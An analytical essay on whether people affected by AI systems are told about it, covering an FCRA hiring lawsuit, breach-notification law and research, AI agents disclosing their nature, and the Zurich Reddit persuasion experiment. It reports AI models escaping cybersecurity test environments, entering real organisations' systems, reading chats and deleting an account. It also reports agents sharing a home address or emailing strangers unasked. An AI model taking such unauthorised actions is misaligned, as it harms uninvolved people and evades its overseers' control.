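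In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, supported much of this reading. Its guidance suggested that a company selling scores to employers could count as a reporting agency if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, so the plaintiffs have to rely on the statute.

Eightfold denies the claims. It told reporters that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", as quoted in the National Law Review. In its motion to dismiss, the company argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the FCRA doesn't cover such software, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

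In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, the trial lawyer Polenberg (2026) argues the company's case at more length. He argues that a firm selling database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data with it. He wants courts to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled the system. If AI hiring tools need new rules, he thinks legislatures should write them.

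These are good questions, but one of Polenberg's arguments would also exempt credit bureaus, which the FCRA was written for. He says AI tools only respond to prompts and don't decide to assess anyone, so their makers don't supply reports. A credit bureau doesn't choose whom to report on either. It produces a report when a lender asks for one. Where the data come from matters more. If Eightfold analyses only a résumé and the employer's own files, it is much like a database company. If it adds material from the web, or reuses what applicants told one employer when it scores them for another, it is doing much of what a bureau does. The complaint alleges that Eightfold does both, and the company's public reply disputes at least the claim about web material.

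Eightfold had moved the case from state to federal court by early March, as MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026) reports, and asked for it to be dismissed in April. At the end of April, the parties were still arguing over whether the complaint could go ahead, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the question as open on 1 October.

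The plaintiffs have to prove only that Eightfold skipped the required steps, not that the scores were biased or wrong. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one violation for each of 10,000 applicants would come to $1 million to $10 million. The plaintiffs also rely on a similar California law that sets a minimum of $10,000 per person, but that minimum doesn't apply in class actions like this one.

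A win for the plaintiffs would help Pell only if an outside vendor had compiled her profile. The recruiter would then have needed her written permission before ordering it. This is a much stronger protection than a notice, and having to ask 2,000 strangers for permission would make this kind of search impractical. But if the logistics company ran the agent itself, it could argue that nobody had supplied a report to anyone. Vendors would therefore have a reason to sell agents that customers run themselves, much as some Polish data brokers were expected to become processors.

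### Why credit alerts are feasible

Sweden can notify people of every credit check because of how its credit reporting works. Only a few credit bureaus issue reports, and they need a licence that they could lose. UC's *Privacy noticies* says that its register contains every resident over the age of 15, and the bureaus can match people to an official identity number and a registered address. The law requires a notice when a bureau releases a credit report, which the bureau has to record anyway to bill the customer. The law also requires a legitimate need for the check, so the person notified can object that there was none.

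AI agents in general have almost none of this. Anyone can run one without a licence, including the man who looks Pell up before dinner. A few large developers supply the most capable models, but people can also download models and run them on their own computers, where no company sees what the agent does.

Identifying the right person to notify is just as difficult. An agent usually starts from a name and some web pages, and it can easily merge two people, as happened in Pell's profile. If it used the same profile to address a notice, it might write to the other Joan Pell and tell her about a stranger's job prospects.

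It is also unclear which event would trigger a notice. An agent might search for Pell's name, open a page that mentions her, save a sentence about her, or give her a score. A notice for every page would send her too many messages, but if she were notified only when an agent scored her, she would not hear about the man who only wants to know what she has been up to. There is also no general rule, like the Swedish requirement of a legitimate need, about who may use an agent to look someone up.

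A hiring platform like Eightfold could send each applicant a copy of her profile and score, with the employer's name on it, when it delivers the score to the employer. The company is identifiable and has a list of business customers, applicants give an email address when they apply, and the software can record each delivery. Each notice would cost little more than an email. Notifying people like Pell, who never applied, would be harder, but the recruiter's agent had found her address by the time it wrote to her.

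## Does telling people about a breach protect them?

Breach notification means telling authorities or affected people that someone accessed data or systems without permission. It can begin only once somebody has noticed the breach, and a company that loses data may not find out for months. A credit bureau, by contrast, always knows when it has released a report, because it sends a bill. Breach notification is the only kind of notice in this field that researchers have studied for years, so it offers the best evidence on whether being told helps. For Joan Pell, it matters at the last stage, when the recruiter's agent mails the folder of profiles to a supplier.

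### Who has to tell whom

California passed the first general breach law in the United States in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A business must tell Californians if an unauthorised person has probably acquired certain unencrypted data about them. The law originally covered a name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or an account number with its access code. Legislators later added medical information, email addresses with their passwords, and other items. A business that only stores data for someone else must alert the data's owner, who then notifies the people affected. Since January 2026, notices have had to be sent within 30 days, though the police can ask for a delay.

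California's breach notification law became famous in 2005 because of ChoicePoint, a data broker that had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. Almost nobody in its files had ever dealt with the company. ChoicePoint first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only people it had a clear duty to tell. After an outcry, it wrote to roughly 110,000 people in other states. By 2018, every American state had its own breach law.

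The GDPR defines a personal data breach more widely, as any security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of any kind of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Article 33 requires the controller to report the breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The controller must also tell the people affected "without undue delay" under Article 34 if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It has to explain in plain language what happened, what may follow, what it is doing about the breach and whom to contact.

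The controller can skip the individual messages if encryption made the data unreadable, or if the controller has since removed the high risk. If writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The authority can overrule a controller that wrongly decided to tell nobody.

The supplier's access to Pell's folder counts as a breach under the European definition, because the supplier was not authorized to see it. But the company might still not tell her. If the supplier is a regular partner that promises to delete the files, the company can argue that the risk is not high, and it would then report to the authority at most. California's law would probably not apply, because its list of protected information does not include a job history, forum posts or another woman's bankruptcy.

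### The European proposal

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that controllers report fewer breaches to the authority. They would report a breach only if it was likely to cause a high risk, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025). TrustArc, a privacy software vendor, points out that the "high risk" threshold already applies to telling individuals.

Like the proposed limits on access requests, this is not law yet. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the Council's version would also lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches companies must report. The governments rejected the Commission's single EU portal for incident reports, and White reports that they prefer an entry point in each country.

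The change to the threshold matters more than the longer deadline, which seems harmless. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the longer deadline to make "very little difference" to most companies, because first reports lack detail anyway. Today a company that mistakes a high-risk breach for a medium-risk one must still report it to the authority, which can order the company to write to the people affected. Under the proposal, the same mistake would leave both the authority and those people unaware of the breach.

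The data protection authorities nevertheless support both changes, according to the slide deck *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, which summarises their joint opinion of February 2026. Their support is some evidence in the changes' favour, since they read the reports and could spend the time saved on serious cases. But a company's own rating of the risk would then decide almost everything, and a company that has just lost data has reasons to rate it low.

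### Fewer identity thefts, by a little

The best-known study of the American laws is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011). Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could check whether reports of identity theft in a state fell after its law took effect, relative to states without one. They used consumer reports to the Federal Trade Commission of thefts between 2002 and 2009, and controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. The laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average.

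Of every 1,000 thefts that breaches would have led to, then, about 61 did not happen. The estimate could be too low, because people who have just received a breach letter may be more likely to discover and report a theft, which would hide part of the fall. It could be too high if states passed their laws along with other measures against fraud. A state-level comparison also can't show whether the letters made people more careful or the prospect of sending them made companies more careful.

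### What recipients do

A 2012 breach in South Carolina helps isolate the first effect. An intruder copied tax records from the state's revenue department, including about 3.6 million Social Security numbers. Taxpayers had no choice about being in the database, and the state could not stop the intruder once the records were copied, so any protection had to come from the taxpayers themselves. *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (Mikhed and Vogan, 2018) uses credit bureau data to track what they did.

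Some of the people directly exposed froze their credit files, which stops lenders from opening the files and makes it hard to borrow in their name. Others began monitoring their files. They kept using their existing cards and stayed with their lenders. People who had only seen news of the breach hardly reacted. This is decent evidence that it matters whether people know a breach affects them personally, though South Carolina also publicised the breach heavily and offered free credit monitoring, so the letters alone did not cause the reaction.

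Surveys suggest that many people accept protection that the sender of a breach notice has arranged and paid for, but few arrange their own. In a survey that RAND, a research institute, published in 2016, 62% of Americans who remembered a breach notice had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, and 44% had known about the breach before the notice came. In a 2021 survey by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that helps victims, only 3% of recipients had frozen their credit after a notice, and 16% had done nothing. People must arrange a freeze themselves with three credit bureaus, but it can block a fraud, while monitoring only reports it afterwards.

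Many people never learn of a breach. In *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) asked 413 people for their email addresses and searched for the addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a public service that collects leaked account data. They found breaches for 73% of the participants and showed each of these people up to three. The participants had not known about 74% of the breaches they were shown. Most thought the breach would not affect them, and many blamed their own habits rather than the company that had lost the data.

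Participants had no memory of 74% of the breaches that affected them. Some companies may never have sent a letter, and some participants may have read one and forgotten it, so the figure is not the share of letters that went unread.

Unclear letters are part of the problem. Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 breach letters in *You 'Might' Be Affected* and found them long and hard to read. Many played down the chance that the recipient was affected, and few explained which step to take first. The Identity Theft Resource Center has since found that most recent American notices leave out how the attack happened. A person who reads only that "an incident" involved "certain information" can't judge whether to change a password or watch her bank account.

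Better wording helps somewhat. Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) varied the message in a later experiment with 1,386 people whose passwords had leaked. A warning about the consequences made people more likely to say they would change the password. Only those who got both the warning and instructions were more likely to actually change it.

### What firms do

The pressure on companies is harder to measure, because breaches prevented by good security are hard to count. A 2006 study by Acquisti, Friedman and Telang estimated that a company's share price fell by about 0.6% immediately after it announced a breach. In interviews that researchers at Berkeley published the following year, security chiefs credited the notification laws with getting their managers to focus on security and spend money on it. However, the researchers interviewed only a few security chiefs, who had an interest in bigger security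 budgets.

Murciano-Goroff (2019) used a more objective measure. He tracked how up to date the web server software of more than 200,000 American organisations was, and found that California's law improved it only modestly.

A company that never looks for intrusions has none to report, so a duty to disclose is most helpful to the customers of companies that were already careful. Events between AI developers in the summer of 2026 suggest that one company's public disclosure can partly remedy this by prompting another company to look for intrusions.

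### The intrusions of 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company told users that an autonomous AI agent had been responsible, that it did not know which model was behind the agent, and that everyone should replace their access tokens as a precaution. The company said it had informed the police and would contact affected parties "directly as required".

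OpenAI discovered its own part later. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It notified Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. One internal team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant.

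OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to start searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

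That search had covered 141,006 test runs and missed some. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. (The UK AI Security Institute separately reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test of its own, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.)

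| Organisation entered | When | Developer identified it | Developer sent notice | Had the organisation noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | Yes |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's first review | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Two had not; the third was out of reach at first |
| One more, in Anthropic's later review | January | August | After the discovery in August | Not public |

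Once Anthropic knew, it sent notice fairly quickly, taking three days over a weekend. The GDPR gives a controller about that long to notify its authority, though stolen passwords may stay usable in the meantime. The more important delay came before anyone looked. At least 88 days passed between an intrusion in April and the notice, and at least six months for the one in January.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler rightly concludes from this that the party that caused the harm held the main record of it, and read that record only after an outside event. But the firm is wrong that the affected companies in both matters failed to spot the activity. Hugging Face spotted, stopped and announced it before OpenAI had made the connection. OpenAI's notice added the identity of the intruder and access to its records. Notice therefore mattered less as a safeguard for Hugging Face, which would have been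 protected without it, than for the two organisations that Anthropic reached, which might never have known otherwise.

### From the laboratory to the person in the database

All of these notices went to organisations. The people whose data the organisations held are one step further along.

Hugging Face may have had few people to tell. Its later investigation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the tests, and the only customer records they had read were technical data about searches. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that the company notified affected members and data protection agencies after a different breach in 2024. Its first notice in 2026 mentions only law enforcement. That is understandable if the agents reached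 little personal data, but the company had not finished checking when it published the notice.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to notify the owners of the services, but an account usually belongs to a customer, who would hear of it only if the service passed the message on. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not name the services. However, Modal, a cloud company, confirmed that one of its customers was involved.

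In the clearest case, Anthropic wrote in July that a model had got into a database with "several hundred rows of production data". In September it added that the organisation ran an app with 433 users, and that the model had downloaded all their email addresses, read user data, retrieved chat histories and deleted one user's account. At one point the model noted that these were real people. In the January case, another model read the personal information of one person connected with the organisation it had entered.

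Anthropic says it has notified all affected parties, but it seems to mean the organisations. There appears to be no public confirmation that any of the 433 users, or the individual in the January case, received a message. They can't work it out from the news either, because Anthropic did not name the organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). Keeping the names private is reasonable while a company repairs its systems, but less so if the company never tells its users. The person whose account disappeared may have assumed a fault and signed up again.

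Existing law places the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. If the GDPR applied to the app, its operator was the controller, and the 72 hours began when it became aware of the breach, probably when Anthropic's message arrived. The operator then had to decide whether the risk to its users was high. It could well be, since a stranger had obtained private conversations, but that depends on what people had written. The operator might argue that the risk was low because the stranger was an AI company running a test, with no wish to exploit anyone. That may be true, but it relies on the intruder's own account of what happened to the data.

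The operator might not have to notify its users under American state laws, which generally don't cover email addresses without passwords or ordinary chats.

No breach law clearly requires the AI developer to notify the people affected. The drafters assumed the intruder would be a criminal who would never notify anyone, so they put the duty on the breached organization. In this case, the intruder was a known company with a legal department and a step-by-step record of what its model had read. The company was better able than the app's operator to identify exactly whose data were involved, and the operator had not noticed the intrusion.

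European law might still impose duties on the developer on another basis. Discussing the Hugging Face incident, *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026), a paper on privacy law and AI, argues that responsibility should fall on those who set the purposes and means of the activity in which the agents were used. On that view, a developer whose test records contain 433 people's addresses and chats could be a controller of those copies. It would then have its own duties, perhaps including a duty under Article 14 of the GDPR to notify those people within a month of obtaining the data. In the April case, that month would have ended before anyone at the company read the record. The developer would reply that it never decided to collect anything, and courts have not settled the point.

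If the developer did owe people notice, it could easily send it, because the model had already collected their addresses. But a message from an AI company they had never dealt with, admitting that its software had read their chats, would look a lot like phishing. The app's operator would be a better sender, with the developer supplying the list of affected people, the facts and the money. The developer should also ask for confirmation that the message went out, and contact people itself if the operator refuses or has gone out of business.

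Without such a check, a user learns of a breach only if the developer finds the intrusion, the organisation receives the notice and writes to its users, and the user reads the message. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, a user learns what happened in only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of cases. Mayer and colleagues' result suggests that 80% is too high for the last step.

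Contracts can fix part of this. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with AI providers and test vendors require notice of incidents that start on the vendor's side. Such terms help customers, but an organisation whose systems a model enters by accident may have no contract with the developer, and its users certainly don't. The testing practices that Anthropic drew up in August require isolation, advance checks, clear limits on the task and live monitoring that alerts a human. These should make intrusions rarer, but the practices set no deadline for telling an outsider.

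### Harm without a breach

An AI system can also harm someone without a data breach. Pell lost her chance of an interview because of another woman's bankruptcy. An agent might overload a small shop's website or cancel a stranger's booking. Breach laws don't cover most of these harms, because they apply only when someone has accessed, taken or destroyed protected data.

KC and colleagues describe an even harder case, because every step in it is lawful. A cancer survivor, who under national law does not have to tell insurers about the old diagnosis, talks to a chatbot about the fear of relapse. Later the same chatbot helps fill in an insurance form. It doesn't mention cancer, but it adds regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break from its memory. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. The chatbot company has had no breach and the insurer has only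 read the form it received, so neither has an incident to report.

Newer laws require reports about AI incidents specifically, but the reports go to governments. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. In a fundamental rights case, the authority must pass the report on to the bodies that protect those rights. The article does not require anyone to tell the person whose rights the system violated. Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, it depends on a high-risk classification that the EU has postponed.

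Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It is debatable whether this duty covers the 2026 intrusions. KC and colleagues note that the Act excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a developer that thought its test was sealed off would say it never intended to test in those conditions. The argument for exclusion is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and was released that same month.

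California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a case in which a model reads 433 people's chats may not qualify. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

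Criminal prosecution is no substitute for notifying people. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which is difficult when no employee told the models to attack Hugging Face, and the people affected could wait years to learn anything from the case.

Lawmakers could close much of the gap with a short addition to the reporting rules. A developer that reports an incident would have to state whom it has identified as affected, whether those people know, and who will tell them and by when. The authority could then follow up on missing notices, as a data protection authority can under Article 34. California's law already lets members of the public report incidents to the same office, but the users of that app could hardly do so without knowing that a model had read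 their chats.

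## Should an AI agent say what it is when it contacts someone?

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, deal with the buyers. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that the buyer turned up late at night and that Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out, did not know anyone was coming, and learned of the visit from Muse afterwards.

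It is unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Robb had entered his address as the pickup point and approved automatic replies, but he says Muse never asked him before sharing the address or arranging the visit. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) quotes no finding from Meta on this case. A Meta manager promised to look into it and said that in similar earlier reports, Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission correctly.

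That dispute is between Robb and Meta, but the non-user here is the buyer. He went to a stranger's building at night because of messages that no human had written or read, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he knew this. Muse could easily have told him by adding one sentence to the messages it was already sending. By contrast, the users of the app that a Claude model broke into were hard to notify because someone had to find them and decide to write.

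### Three things to disclose

In that sentence, the agent could have told the buyer that it was an AI, whom it was acting for, or whether a human had seen the message. He already knew whose keyboard it was, so he didn't need to be told whom the agent was acting for. Knowing that he was dealing with an AI might have made him more careful, but plenty of automated messages are reliable, such as parcel notifications. Knowing whether a human had seen the message would have helped him most. If the message had read "Matt hasn't confirmed this time yet", he would probably have waited for Matt.

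Joan Pell also knew on whose behalf the email was sent, because it carried the recruiter's name. If the recruiter had picked her out and read the message, she could take it as a sign of real interest. If his agent had sent 50 such emails in an afternoon and he had read none of them, she might not have replied, or might have asked what the agent had found out about her.

Meta (2025) tells people who chat with businesses that replies from its AI are labeled "generated by AI". The label doesn't show whether anyone at the business has read the reply, which can be hard to determine. For example, Meta (2026) describes an earlier Marketplace feature that answers buyers with details from the listing, including the pickup location. Sellers can preview and edit these replies when they create the listing, so a person may have approved the words before the buyer asked anything.

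Muse also phones businesses for its users, and Meta is reportedly testing handing some of these calls to human staff (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta Muse uses human staff for some functions*). If Muse announced itself as an AI on every call, the announcement would sometimes be false. But a restaurant that hears a human voice shouldn't assume the caller is the customer. The restaurant mostly wants to know whether the customer has agreed to the booking, and the staff member calling may not know.

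### Whom is the agent acting for?

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has dealt with this question for centuries. Suppose a broker (the agent) buys a painting from a gallery (the third party) for a collector (the principal). If the broker names the collector, the contract binds the gallery and the collector but not the broker.

The collector is an *unidentified* principal if the broker admits to having a client but won't name him, and an *undisclosed* principal if the gallery thinks she is buying for herself. The broker may keep quiet in either case, but she then becomes a party to the contract, so the gallery can demand the money from her. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that she is liable because a gallery that doesn't know who the collector is can't judge whether he will pay, and one that doesn't know he exists can judge only the broker.

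Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the "disclosure problem" for AI agents and, like Kolt, object that computer scientists have mostly left third parties out. They expect most online purchases to raise no such problem, since a shop's software asks for a name and a means of payment before it completes a sale. The problem arises when an agent can negotiate or make promises before that point. Their example is a bot that books restaurant tables to resell them. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and may not know whom to pursue.

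Their remedy is to make disclosure part of the honesty that developers already train into their models, so that an agent identifies itself as an AI and names the person it represents. They add that a court might hold developers liable for harm if they hide an agent's existence or leave disclosure out of its training.

This uses agency law as a model for design, though Kolt notes an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents in the legal sense. The comparison fails because the legal rule relies on the agent being personally liable. A broker who conceals her client may have to pay for the painting herself. Software has no money and nobody can sue it, so concealment carries no penalty unless lawmakers or courts make the developer or the user pay.

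Robb's case was also the reverse of the restaurant's, because Muse named its principal but did not disclose that it was an AI agent. If Robb had refused to sell at the price Muse accepted, the buyer could have argued that Robb gave Muse *apparent authority*, meaning that he led others to rely on its messages by letting it answer from his account. That argument would protect the deal, but it would not help a buyer whose only complaint is a wasted trip.

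### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. Under Article 50(5), this information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty has applied since August 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

The duty may extend to someone who merely receives an agent's email. The Slovenian regulator AKOS sets four conditions for it: the system must be an AI system, its purpose must include interacting with people, the communication must be direct, and a person must be on the other end. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists AI agents among the systems covered, and the European Commission (2026) named them alongside chatbots when it published its guidelines on Article 50 in July.

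The Act protects "the natural persons concerned", a wider group than users, although Paul Weiss's summary refers to telling users. That wording counts against a provider who objects that its agent is meant to interact with the user and that email is only a tool, like a printer. The provider has a better argument from the word "directly" if the recruiter reads each draft and presses send, because he is then the one communicating with Pell and the agent has only helped him write. But if the agent sends the email and answers her reply by itself, the interaction seems as direct as it could be. Companies will probably argue most about the cases in between, where the recruiter approves the first message and the agent handles the rest.

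The provider need not disclose what is already "obvious" to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The law firm William Fry describes this exception as narrow. A cartoon robot on a shop's help page might qualify, but an email under a recruiter's name or a chat from a private seller's account would not.

Article 50(1) binds the provider, so it applies even when someone uses an agent in private life. The man who looks Pell up before dinner owes her nothing under the GDPR, but if his agent writes to her by itself, the provider should have built in the disclosure. But Article 50(1) puts no duty on a deployer who deletes the disclosure from the agent's template, unless the deployer built the agent and is therefore also its provider.

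American law has no general requirement that an AI agent say what it is, and the state rules mostly protect customers. Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or nearly all automatic, so it may not cover a person's account that an agent uses for a day.

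Utah's law, in force since 2024 and narrowed in 2025, requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions. Other businesses need only give pull notice. Maine went further in September 2025 by requiring businesses to tell consumers clearly when they are dealing with a chatbot that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. These laws probably don't entitle Pell to notice, since a recruiter's email is neither a sale nor a campaign message and a job candidate is not obviously a consumer.

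In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them need consent before ringing a mobile phone, and usually before ringing a home. The call must begin by identifying whoever is responsible for it, but the ruling doesn't require callers to disclose that the voice is artificial. Later in 2024 the FCC proposed requiring such a disclosure. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the agency's reading of the statute, which makes the 2024 ruling less secure.

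| Rule | Must the sender disclose that it is an AI? | Must it disclose whom it acts for? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless obvious | No |
| California | Only to avoid liability for deception about a sale or vote | No |
| Utah | If a consumer asks, or in high-risk professional services | No |
| Maine | If a reasonable consumer could be misled | No |
| Federal rules on artificial voices | No | Yes, at the start of the call |
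| Agency law | No | No, but a silent agent becomes liable on the contract |

None of these rules requires a sender to disclose whether a human has seen the message, which is what Robb's buyer most needed to know. European law does require the information in the right-hand column for Pell, because the company must name itself in its Article 14 notice, which is due by its first message to her. A lawful first email from a hiring agent in Europe should therefore both disclose that it comes from an AI and name the company.

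### What disclosure costs the sender

Many companies would rather not have their AI agents identify themselves. For *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) worked with a financial services company that made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. They randomly assigned each customer to a human caller or a chatbot with a convincing voice, and varied whether and when the chatbot revealed what it was. The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers cut the calls short and rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script.

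The loss was smaller when the chatbot identified itself only after the conversation, and among customers who had used AI before. The experiment covered one company and one kind of call, and many more people have used AI since, so 80% is not a reliable estimate of the loss today.

Later experiments had mixed results. Mozafari and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Me, I'm a Bot*, found that disclosure reduced trust when the service mattered a lot to customers, but helped the company when the chatbot failed to solve their problem, perhaps because people expected less of it. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written replies made people who had described a personal difficulty feel more "heard" than human replies did, but labeling the replies as AI reduced the effect. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that observers consistently trusted people who admitted to using AI in their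 work less than people who kept quiet about it. Observers trusted people even less when somebody else exposed their AI use.

A company that expects not to be caught therefore has a reason to keep its AI agent from disclosing what it is. Suppose the company builds its own calling agent and makes a million calls in Europe. It earns €50 per sale and sells to 10% of people if the agent doesn't disclose that it is an AI, or 2% if it does. Silence brings in an extra 80,000 sales, worth €4 million. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the maximum is €15 million, silence is profitable unless the company thinks it has more than about a 27% chance of receiving that fine. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and people who never find out that an AI called them won't know to complain.

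The 80% drop in sales shows that most of the buyers cared who was calling and would have refused had they known it was a chatbot. A larger effect gives recipients a stronger claim to disclosure. Companies sometimes cite results like these as a reason not to require it, arguing that customers are prejudiced against a competent machine and miss good offers. That may be true of some customers, and others may have disliked automated calls and hung up before hearing the offer. But people are entitled to decide how to spend their evening without showing that the machine was worse at its job.

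### Contact that nobody asked for

An unwanted message from an AI agent can still be unwelcome when the agent says what it is. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a project that gives AI models from several developers computers, email accounts and a shared goal, and lets the public watch them. In December 2025 the goal was to perform acts of kindness. On Christmas Day an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped design the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Other well-known programmers got similar messages.

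Pike answered with a furious public post. The agent had signed with the name of the model and of AI Village, so he had not been deceived. He objected to the industry behind it and to receiving machine-made gratitude at all. The programmer Simon Willison used the project's public records to work out that the agent had found Pike's email address in the data attached to a change he had once made to public code. Willison argued that a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

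AI Village had already reported that a group of its agents sent about 300 such emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or made-up information, though many reached nobody because the agents had invented the addresses. After Pike's complaint, Sage told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

The signature let other people trace the message to an organisation within a day or so, and the organisation changed its practice. An anonymous note from "an admirer" would have annoyed Pike less, but it wouldn't have led to that change. Still, the signature didn't address his actual complaint, which was that nobody had decided he was worth writing to. To avoid that complaint, the organisation needed to have someone read the message before it went out, or not send it.

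### Telling people afterwards

Starting in November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that the first could tailor its argument. The researchers checked each comment for harmful content before posting it, but that didn't make the experiment acceptable.

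The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after posting the comments, and the moderators told the forum in April. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, and that no user had said they suspected an AI wrote them. People evidently can't be relied on to spot such messages themselves.

The late notice let members complain, and the moderators published the account names so that people could check whom they had argued with. It also led the university to promise stricter ethical review, Reddit to ban the accounts and threaten legal action, and the researchers to decide not to publish. The notice probably had some deterrent effect, because other researchers now know they may face similar consequences.

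The announcement did much less for the people who had taken part without knowing it. They could no longer refuse, and the system had already generated guesses about them. The announcement was made publicly rather than sent to each person, so someone who had changed her mind in January and stopped visiting the forum may still believe that a trauma counsellor persuaded her.

Even people who read the announcement may not have gone back to their earlier views. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students invented scores on a test of judgement, then told them the scores were fake. The students' opinions of their own ability were still biased towards those scores. A fuller explanation that described this tendency removed most of the effect. A notice after deception should therefore go to each person and explain how the deception worked on them, not just announce that some accounts were fake.

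An apology may be enough when the harm is a misunderstanding between two people. Robb and his buyer eventually made up. Late notice worked for them because each knew who the other was and the loss was one evening.

### The case against disclosing everything

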